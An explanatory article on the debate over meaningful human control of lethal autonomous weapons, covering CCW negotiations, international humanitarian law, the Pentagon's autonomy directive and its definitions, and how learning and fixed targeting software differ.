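# Meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons: semi-autonomous systems, learning systems and accountability

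## What is meaningful human control, and why was it proposed?

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to direct its use and answer for its effects. The phrase is used mainly in the debate over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states agreed on a mandate that same year to discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal meetings began in May 2014, and a group of governmental experts later took over the work.

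Participants in these talks disagree about how much human control is enough, who has to exercise it, and at what point in an attack. Hardly any of them defend weapons that no human controls at all.

### The steps of an attack

An attack is a series of tasks, and machines took over some of them long ago. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a think tank in Washington, lists acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition to the target. Armed forces call the whole sequence the kill chain. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, also includes checking what the attack did.

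Diplomats have reduced the chain to three verbs: identify, select and engage. Suppose a drone circles over a road with an ambulance, two trucks and a tank on it. Identifying means working out what each object is, selecting means choosing one to attack, here the tank, and engaging means using force against it, such as by firing a missile. A person watching through the drone's camera can do all three, only select the target, or launch the drone and do none of them.

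The CCW expert group adopted its current characterisation of LAWS on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, analyses the wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The characterisation covers any grouping of weapons and other technology that is "capable" of doing all three tasks, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the wording refers to capability, a weapon that can do all three tasks alone seems to meet the description even when its crew selects targets by hand. Sari also points out that, on a literal reading, sensors and analytical software elsewhere in a network might count as parts of the weapon because they could feed into a strike.

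Telling a weapon in advance what kinds of object it may hit does not count as human intervention. The experts had settled this in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which keeps a system within the characterisation even if a human has set its target parameters. They found it harder to agree on which tasks to list. A draft they discussed in September 2025 had only "select and engage", and delegates spent much of a week arguing over whether to add "identify", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, recounts. Adding a task would narrow the class of weapons covered. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari treats selection without human intervention as the core of the definition.

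### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes the person's role in relation to the machine. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only when a person commands it to. According to definitions cited in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a weapon with a human "on the loop" selects targets and delivers force by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it, and a weapon with the human "out of the loop" does the same with no human input or interaction. Roughly, a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, has a human in the loop, and a supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop.

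These labels are useful, but they describe only a person's position relative to the loop. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) imagine a person in a room who must press a button to fire a weapon each time a light bulb goes on. This person is in the loop by any definition but has almost no control, because they know nothing about the target, the surroundings or the consequences.

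By 2015, at least 30 countries had defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft that could fire faster than a crew could approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre still count these systems as being under human control, because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system, and watch it so that they can turn it off. People can therefore have control without approving every shot. The word "meaningful" is an attempt to distinguish such control from merely being in the loop, which doesn't guarantee control.

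### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies to every weapon, and arguments about lethal autonomous weapons rely mainly on three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at military targets. A drone's crew may strike a tank but not an ambulance. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Flattening an apartment block full of families to kill one sniper on its roof would break this rule, even though the sniper is a lawful target. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. A commander who plans to bomb an arms depot next to a market should check that the depot is still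 in use and, if possible, strike at night when the market is empty.

Software can do part of this. For example, it may recognise an enemy radar by its signal quite well. Weighing deaths against military advantage is different because it depends on what the attack is meant to achieve and on a moral view of what it is worth. Horowitz and Scharre report that some critics think people should make such judgments even if machines could make them lawfully.

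Another argument is that the text of the law already assumes human judgment. A briefing paper by Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes for the April 2016 CCW meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, starts from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that the drafters expected people to use their own judgment, one attack at a time. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the drafters in the 1970s had no need to rule out machines that choose targets.

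A person is responsible for an act when others can properly attribute the act and its results to that person, and accountable when an authority, such as a court martial, can demand an explanation and impose consequences. An officer who knowingly orders an unlawful strike is responsible for it even if no investigator ever hears of it. A government may have to explain, and pay compensation for, a strike that went wrong through a fault no individual could have foreseen. Roff and Moyes describe accountability as a process after the event that locates responsibility or liability with human agents. They add that it also affects conduct beforehand, because people who expect to answer for their actions have a reason to adjust them.

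Weapons that choose their own targets strain this arrangement, which was the main reason for demanding meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a weapon that complies with the law when it works properly, but then malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. The people who designed, tested and deployed it can each truthfully say that they did not choose that target. They cite a real case from early in the Iraq War in 2003, when the American Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

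### The first definitions

Article 36, which takes its name from the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons, put forward the phrase in a 2013 paper on British policy. As Horowitz and Scharre summarise it, the paper made three demands:

- Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason why the system has proposed a given object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the attack.
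- A person must start the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

All this applied to individual attacks, though the group accepted that one attack may involve several objects. It held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh and timely thought about target, context and effects.

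The 2016 paper by Roff and Moyes builds the idea up from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The other is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without awareness of what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. From a general look at how people control technology, the authors arrive at four elements:

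- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- There is accountability to a certain standard.

The list assumes that a weapon is a tool for turning someone's intention into a result in a particular place, so the commander has to understand the intention, the tool and the place to predict the result. Roff and Moyes say prediction gets worse when the weapon is less predictable, reliable or transparent, the environment is more complex, the area is wider, or the operation lasts longer. This is probably the most useful part of their account, because it treats control as a matter of degree that a planner can adjust, for instance by shrinking the area or shortening the mission. Their condition on intervention is looser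 than one might expect from a campaign group. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from another system or process instead of a person.

They also spread control over time. Designers, buyers and trainers exercise some of it before hostilities, commanders exercise it during attacks, and investigators and courts complete it afterwards. But neither the earlier nor the later control can replace control during attacks. Approving a campaign plan does not give a general control over each attack within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

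Predictability has since become a subject of diplomatic dispute in itself. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, about the last 15 hours of the September 2026 negotiations. According to the report, American and Russian diplomats deleted language that would have required "predictable and reliable" operation.

### How much must the operator know?

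In May 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of experts critical of autonomous weapons, set out a stricter list of minimum standards. Under these standards, a commander must fully understand the target area and its circumstances, and be able to notice and respond to any changes since the attack was planned. The commander must also think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider the target and the likely harm. Finally, there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

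Horowitz and Scharre object that almost no one has ever fought a war this way. Soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. A definition that outlaws the sling, they argue, has missed whatever is new about autonomy. They work from the other end, by asking how people control the weapons that armies use today without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has only seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers, and then leaves the guidance to the missile. A pilot on a pre-planned bombing mission did not pick the target at all; lawyers, staff officers and commanders did. Horowitz and Scharre judge that humans control the weapon in both cases, and they draw out what such cases have in common:

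- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so as to ensure effective control over its use.

"Sufficient" here means enough to judge lawfulness, which gives a standard for Article 36's term "adequate". No single person needs all the information, as long as each answers for their own part. The third component addresses a danger that was less acute with older weapons. A failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets, whereas a single faulty shell would have hit one.

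The catapult argument is partly fair, but a stone lands within seconds, so the thrower's knowledge of the scene has little time to go out of date. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that Israel's Harpy NG, an armed drone that searches for enemy radars, can fly over an area for up to nine hours without further human action. In that time civilians may arrive, or the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school or a hospital. ICRAC's demand for full awareness is excessive, but its concern about changes after the planning stage applies far more to a weapon like this than to a thrown stone.

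Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether meaningful human control is a legal requirement in its own right, and people who use the phrase still disagree about this. Some see it as a design principle that helps people obey existing law and adds nothing to it. Others take the more demanding view that it is a separate rule, on a par with distinction and proportionality, so a weapon without it would be unlawful even if every strike complied with all the other rules.

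### Control or judgment

Instead of "meaningful human control", the United States' directive on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not prohibit LAWS. The directive's wording fits that policy because a commander can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, and then leave it to find its targets. "Control" suggests that a person continues to have power over the weapon after launch.

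"Appropriate" also lets the level of judgment vary with the weapon and the kind of fighting. Critics of "meaningful human control" usually object that nobody has defined it. Horowitz and Scharre, who are willing to use the phrase, warn that without a definition the debate would merely shift to what "meaningful" means, states might wrongly believe they had settled something, and a treaty built on the phrase could lead to bad policy.

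Defenders of the term have not been very attached to the word "meaningful". Article 36 itself wrote that "significant", "appropriate" or "necessary" would also work, and listed "human judgement" among the equivalents. Roff and Moyes reply that critics who focus on the word misunderstand its function, which is to signal that states still have to work out what form of control is necessary. Amoroso and Tamburrini see the vagueness as a merit and call it "constructive ambiguity", because governments that would never agree on a definition of autonomy can at least start discussing how much control people should keep.

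The vagueness of "meaningful" is a weak reason to prefer the American wording, because "appropriate" is no more precise. The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters more. The person who presses a button when the bulb lights up exercises neither judgment nor meaningful control, but the two formulas differ on a commander who thinks hard, launches a weapon and then cannot intervene. This can be acceptable under the American formula. It can also be acceptable under Article 36's original list, but only within the bounds of a single attack, and it is never acceptable under ICRAC's standards.

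This is why Roff and Moyes worry about the word "attack". The law does not limit how far apart the targets of one attack may be or how long it may last. If a commander may treat a weapon's day-long search for targets across a province as one attack, a single careful judgment that morning covers everything the weapon does that day. Roff and Moyes argue that requiring compliance with the law would not prevent this, because the broad reading of "attack" would itself be accepted as compliance. Requiring control over individual attacks is meant to keep each attack small enough for a person to know something about it.

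The expert group's drafts combined both terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegates then debated what it meant, according to Reaching Critical Will. The choice between them remains open. The CCW's review conference of November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

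### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini take a different route to a definition. They ask what people contribute that the weapon cannot, and they find three roles.

The human is to be a "fail-safe actor" who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians directly or causing them excessive harm. This role could still be needed even if a weapon came to outperform soldiers on average, because learning systems make kinds of errors that people do not, and these could include mistakes that a person would easily catch. In adversarial tests, in which researchers deliberately try to fool a system, image recognisers took school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

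The human is also meant to be an "accountability attractor", someone who can be held responsible for the weapon's attacks. A court can convict someone of a war crime only if it establishes a mental element (intent or knowledge), so control has to be tight enough that someone in the chain has the relevant knowledge when the weapon attacks. Otherwise the commander can plead that the weapon's behaviour was unforeseeable, and the engineers and reviewers can plead that they could not test for every battlefield.

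Finally, the human is to be a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that no artificial agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This role, the most disputed of the three, rests on human dignity and protects combatants as well as civilians. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares the weapon to a lion hunting its prey, and argues that neither the lion nor the algorithm is disrespectful. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that Burri reduces killing to a check on whether the target is legitimate, and leaves out the moral weight of taking or sparing a life. The reply has force, but it seems to apply to ordinary artillery too. A gunner who shells a distant trench makes no decision about any particular soldier in it, yet few people would say that the shell decided. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow that some limited forms of autonomous targeting are compatible with dignity.

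Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that control is meaningful only when people fill all three roles, and the roles call for different arrangements. Someone who acts as a fail-safe has to be able to step in during the attack. A commander who launches a Harpy drone on good intelligence may be answerable for the launch, yet be unable to stop the drone when a radar turns up beside a school eight hours later. With a shield against incoming shells and missiles, an operator who can halt the system may be enough, and dignity is hardly at issue because the target is an object. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore reject a single formula for all weapons. They would make a high level of human control the default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

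## Which weapons are semi-autonomous, and which are learning systems?

People who argue about autonomous weapons often conflate two questions: whether a person or the machine selects the target, and whether the weapon's decision software can change once the weapon is in the field. A fixed system keeps the same decision software from its last test until people deliberately replace it. In a learning system, the software changes in response to data gathered after the system is fielded.

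Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous and whether it is a learning system are separate questions. Suppose a drone circling over a road with an ambulance, two trucks and a tank only marks the vehicles on a screen, and a soldier picks the tank. Engineers retrain the drone's image recognition every night on that day's footage. This drone is both semi-autonomous and a learning system, and someone might worry that its software is no longer what the testers approved. If the drone instead picked out the tank and fired by itself, using software that nobody had changed for thirty years, it would be autonomous but would not learn. A critic could then object that no person chose to hit the tank.

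### The Pentagon's definitions

The American directive on autonomy in weapons was the first policy of such detail that any country made public, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The latest public version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It contains three definitions:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
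- After activation, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails.

A semi-autonomous weapon may do most of the tasks in the kill chain, as long as the operator decides what to engage. The operator may choose a specific target group instead of a single object, but it has to be a "discrete group", such as a particular formation of six enemy tanks on a ridge. A model of tank, such as the T-72, doesn't qualify.

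Most definitions do not depend on whether a weapon can learn. Under them, a weapon could rewrite its own software on the way to the target and still be semi-autonomous if it struck only targets the operator had selected. China's official definition is an exception, since it lists the ability to learn as a characteristic of autonomous weapons.

The wording has changed little since 2012. The 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, used "human operator" where the current 2023 text uses "operator". Human Rights Watch found some of the 2023 changes to definitions and terms problematic, but dropping "human" looks harmless by itself because the current glossary defines an operator as a person.

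On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update is meant to keep pace with AI and respect the chain of command, but the memorandum doesn't specify any change to the definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new text, though the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it.

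### What the label decides

A weapon's category helps determine how many senior Pentagon officials must approve it. The department's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban any of them, although the belief that it does is widespread even within the department, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The phrase "human in the loop" also never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

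The U.S. Department of Defense does require senior officials to review the weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, these officials check that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and that the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also check that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input.

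Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, crewed ships and vehicles, or uncrewed craft on operations, as long as they fire only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming.

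The Pentagon's directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons. Among the weapons it does cover, a gun that selects its own targets is exempt from senior review if it is used to shoot down missiles heading for a base. A drone that searches for tanks on its own needs that review unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives it because of urgent military need. In 2023, Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for keeping that waiver.

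It is unclear how often the review has been used. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed a review, or the ones that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after that year's revision of the directive, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons they had reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't see how the Pentagon classifies the difficult cases. In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Noah Tan thinks the natural reading of the directive is that American forces are not currently authorised to deploy fully autonomous offensive weapons. But the directive only sets out a route to approval, and Tan acknowledges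 that the department has never directly said that it isn't deploying such weapons.

Software changes do matter at one point in this process, after an autonomous weapon has passed the review. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need senior approval in the first place. Its makers must still re-test it after changes, but senior officials need not review it unless it becomes able, and is meant, to choose targets itself. The rule also seems to be written for distinct new versions that someone can submit. Retraining between missions produces such a version, since people train it on field data and then load it onto the weapon. But online learning, in which the system updates itself during use with no human check, may never produce a version that anybody would think of submitting.

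### Four kinds of weapon

Putting the two questions together gives four possibilities.

| | Fixed system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| **A person selects the target** | Guided missile fired at a tank that the gunner has picked; C-RAM gun when its crew must approve each engagement | No fielded weapon publicly confirmed to learn during use |
| **The machine selects the target** | Close-in defence gun on automatic; Harpy loitering munition | No fielded weapon publicly confirmed to learn during use |

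A gunner who fires a guided missile at a tank chooses the target, and the missile's seeker only tracks it. A close-in defence gun, such as the Phalanx on many warships, uses radar to detect an incoming missile and a computer to assess whether it is a threat. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire without waiting for the crew.

Tan calls the radar-hunting Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It seems clearly to meet that definition, since the people who launch it choose an area and a type of target rather than a specific target group. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, so weapons were selecting their own targets decades before people worried about them learning on the battlefield.

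The right-hand column is harder to fill because no government or manufacturer appears to have confirmed fielding a weapon that updates itself during use. Retraining between missions is easier to imagine, and it would move a weapon from the left-hand column to the right without any visible change. Two identical drones could belong in different columns if one army sends its footage back to the engineers for retraining and the other discards it.

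Public accounts of many newer weapons give enough detail to choose a row but not a column. One example is Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets where jamming has cut off radio control. If the reports are right, it belongs in the bottom row, but they do not cover whether Russian engineers retrain it on what it records.

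Even its place in the bottom row is open to some dispute. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the same paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Part of the difficulty is that their definition of autonomy is stricter than the Pentagon's. They require a drone to work out for itself how to achieve a goal, including its route, how to navigate without GPS, what to hit and how. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon only has to be able to select and engage targets, so the Harpy qualifies, though it probably wouldn't meet their definition.

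Bondar and Mande also warn that Russia is "learning from every engagement". They mean that its army is gaining experience, and it can gain a great deal even if the drone's software does not learn.

### Where the categories break down

The U.S. Department of Defense's definitions depend mostly on the word "select", but the Department defines target selection only as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to identify potential targets by itself, so only the words "for engagement" distinguish selecting a target from identifying one. Suppose a program scans a valley, discards forty vehicles and shows the operator the remaining one, labelled "tank". When the operator clicks on it, the operator has officially selected the target and the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, although the software did all the sorting.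 The CCW expert group at least lists identifying and selecting as separate tasks, whereas the Department defines selection in terms of identification.

A weapon can also change category with its mode. American forces have used the C-RAM gun, a land-based relative of the Phalanx, to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at their bases. When the crew must approve each engagement, the gun is semi-autonomous. When it fires by itself under the crew's supervision, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Pentagon reviews a weapon with both modes as autonomous, which is sensible, though a gun like this is exempt from that review because it defends a base against objects.

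A weapon can meet both definitions if it has an autonomous mode that nobody plans to use, because an autonomous weapon is defined by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what someone has "intended" it to do. Tan describes the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, which can carry out an entire mission while an operator supervises. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage, so the drones are reportedly run as semi-autonomous weapons even though they could be autonomous.

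The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also depends on intention, so a drone with a dormant ability to select targets might never reach the senior review. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories. But the classification still depends on people continuing to follow that order in wartime, perhaps when jamming has cut the link to the operator and the drone could carry on alone. The expert group's characterisation of LAWS is based on capability, so it could count the same drone as a lethal autonomous weapon.

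Some missiles have no separate modes, but the label still depends on how people use them. A lock-on-after-launch missile flies towards an area, switches on its seeker and homes in on what the seeker finds. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will see only the targets the operator has chosen. A crew that fires at a lone warship they spotted a minute ago clearly meets this condition. If they fire the same missile into a crowded strait based on an hour-old report, it starts to look autonomous, because they know less about what the seeker will find.

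It can be difficult to establish after an attack whether a weapon acted autonomously, as the dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full. An investigator could take a Kargu-2 apart to learn what it can do, but would still need to know what the crew did in Libya to classify those attacks.

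Records of how a weapon selects targets would help to classify it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous systems to record their target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also write the Pentagon's review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise these systems and intervene. A separate bill by Senator Adam Schiff, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026, proposes design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which would make a weapon's classification matter less.

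The three categories do not rank weapons from most to least human control. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Their operators selected the final target groups on screen, but the drones could adjust their flight, identify and rank targets and detonate on impact after losing the radio signal. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could also pursue a selected target without a data link. A person chooses the target for weapons like these but may then be unable to call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside it. The operator of a supervised autonomous weapon can, by definition, intervene, even though the machine chose the target.

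### Proposals to redraw the definitions

The order for a new directive prompted several proposals. Tan would tighten the existing definitions, while Bondar and Mande would extend them to software. Both proposals keep target selection as the test, and neither adds anything about learning.

Tan's main concern is what counts as a specific target group. In one scenario, reconnaissance aircraft find a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it twenty minutes later. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. It requires weapons to stay within the time and area the commander intended, which would limit the search, but a drone may be unable to tell whether a tank inside that area belonged to the original formation. Tan adds that if the swarm then attacks unlawfully,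 it is unclear whether the commander who approved the first target package would be responsible. Defining the group by how long its members stay together, or by whether someone has kept them in view, would deal with this case. Tan asks the Pentagon to clarify the boundary but doesn't propose one.

Tan also asks where AI agents fit. The company Scale AI has promoted what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. Such an agent does not fire a weapon, but it might shape every decision made before one is fired.

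Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. Their evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, where drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Hitting one target with one small drone typically takes three to six people, so armies are turning to software to coordinate large numbers of drones. As this software improves, they argue, the decision to strike will move from the drone to the program that directs it.

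Under the definitions in the Pentagon's glossary, a drone can be neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous. Suppose a program assigns targets to fifty drones, and each drone attacks only what the program tells it to. Considered individually, a drone is not autonomous, because it doesn't select its target. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because an operator must select the target, and the glossary defines an operator as a person. The drones fit neither definition unless they and the program count as one weapon.

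The proposal is less clear about how much other software it would cover. Bondar and Mande's definition requires an agent that can select and engage targets by itself, which excludes a program that only suggests targets for a person to approve. Yet they also write that the directive would apply to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would include a program that spots a convoy in satellite pictures and passes the location to an analyst. The narrow version would mostly cover future systems, since Bondar and Mande expect the software to work without a human operator "soon", while the broad version would apply weapon rules to much of military intelligence work.

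Members of the House of Representatives have drafted a version of the defence bill that would leave the definition of a weapon unchanged and instead have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover software that develops targets or recommends engagements, even if a person approved every strike.

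## How can a weapon's software change after it is fielded?

People can change a weapon's software by loading a new version, or the software can adjust itself using data the weapon records. In AI-guided drones, the part most likely to change is the recogniser, which identifies objects in camera images. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation that turns the brightness of an image's pixels into a score for each type of object, such as "tank", "truck" or "ambulance".

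### Training, weights and inference

Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) describes these as "if-then" rules. They work well for something like a radar with a known frequency, but nobody can write such a rule for what a tank looks like from every angle, in rain or half under a net. Engineers instead write a calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how much each feature of a picture counts towards each score. A small network for a drone may have a few million weights.

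Training is the search for good weights. People label a large collection of pictures, and a computer runs each picture through the network, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Inference is the use of the finished network to score new pictures, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

A toy recogniser might check for just three features: a long barrel (weight 0.8), a boxy body (0.1) and a red cross (0). It adds up the weights of the features present and treats any object scoring above 0.5 as a military target. A tank, with a long barrel and a boxy body, scores 0.9, while an ambulance, with a boxy body and a red cross, scores 0.1. Training produced the weights, and inference is the step of adding them up.

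A weapon can therefore use machine learning without being a learning system. Hua introduces machine learning weapons as constantly "learning" and so hard to predict, but that is true only if training continues in service. Later in the article, Hua separates traditional neural networks, which engineers train before use, from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results. Hua writes that reinforcement learning merges training with use, but it doesn't have to. Hua's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Developers can stop that kind of training whenever they like and use the weights unchanged.

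### Frozen models and retraining between missions

A fixed system has a frozen model, meaning its weights do not change in service. The weapon's behaviour can still vary widely, because the model's scores depend on the camera image. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven of Russia's V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. A frozen network with a fixed instruction to circle when the camera picks up several vehicles at once would be enough to produce this behaviour without any learning, even though it looks like adaptation.

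Tracking software is a borderline case. Once a drone has locked on to a truck, it has to follow the truck as it turns and grows larger in the picture. Some common tracking programs do this by revising a stored image of the target many times a second. Strictly speaking, such a program adjusts itself during use, but the changes affect only how the drone follows one target, and they disappear when the flight ends. Arguments about learning weapons mostly concern lasting changes in what a weapon treats as a target.

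Retraining between missions can take a lot of work. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how the Avengers team, now part of Ukraine's defence ministry, did it. In 2022, as Russian columns drove through northern Ukraine, the team trained networks on footage from fixed cameras along the main roads. These networks became much less useful when the Russians withdrew from the north. The team switched to drone footage, in which vehicles appear at different sizes and from different angles, and wrote a common standard for labelling it. It also built a separate set of test pictures, which covers cases such as a tank in a bush or under an anti-drone net. None of these pictures are used in training, because a network can do perfectly on the pictures it trained on and badly on new ones.

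People can test retrained software and refuse to load it, but this helps only if someone does the testing. According to CSIS, a Russian product called Mushtra-E automates the whole cycle of taking in data, validating it, retraining the network and sending it back to the drones. Unless an engineer examines each version before it goes out, this is effectively online learning rather than retraining between missions. CSIS does not report that Russian forces use Mushtra-E, and by August 2025 industry observers thought that its developer, Kronshtadt, was heading for bankruptcy.

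### Online learning

In online learning, no person checks a change to the weights before the weapon acts on it. The basic update rule is the same one that engineers use in ordinary training:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

The old weights are the numbers the network used for its latest score. The error measures how far that score was from the right answer, for example as half the square of the difference. For each weight, the gradient measures how quickly the error would grow if that weight rose a little. The minus sign means each weight moves in the opposite direction, so that the error shrinks. The step size sets how far the weights move. The network learns slowly with a small step, while a single picture can change it a lot with a large one.

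Suppose the toy recogniser is shown an army lorry, which has a boxy body but no barrel and no red cross. It scores the lorry 0.1, and the feedback gives the right answer as 1. If the error is half the squared difference between the two, the gradient for each feature in the picture is the score minus the right answer, here 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the gradient for each absent feature is zero. With a step size of 0.5, the weight for a boxy body becomes 0.1 − 0.5 × (−0.9) = 0.55. The next army lorry will score 0.55, so the recogniser will treat it as a target.

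Real systems use much smaller steps and add refinements, but they still need the "right answer". People supply it in a laboratory, but in the field it has to come from an operator's correction, another sensor, or the software's own estimate of what the weapon hit.

### Updates across a fleet

Engineers can also send what one machine recorded to all the others. Ukraine's Zvook, for example, is a sensor network, not a weapon, that uses microphones to detect drones and missiles over about 20,000 square kilometres. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings. The team then trains the network to recognise the new sound and updates every station remotely.

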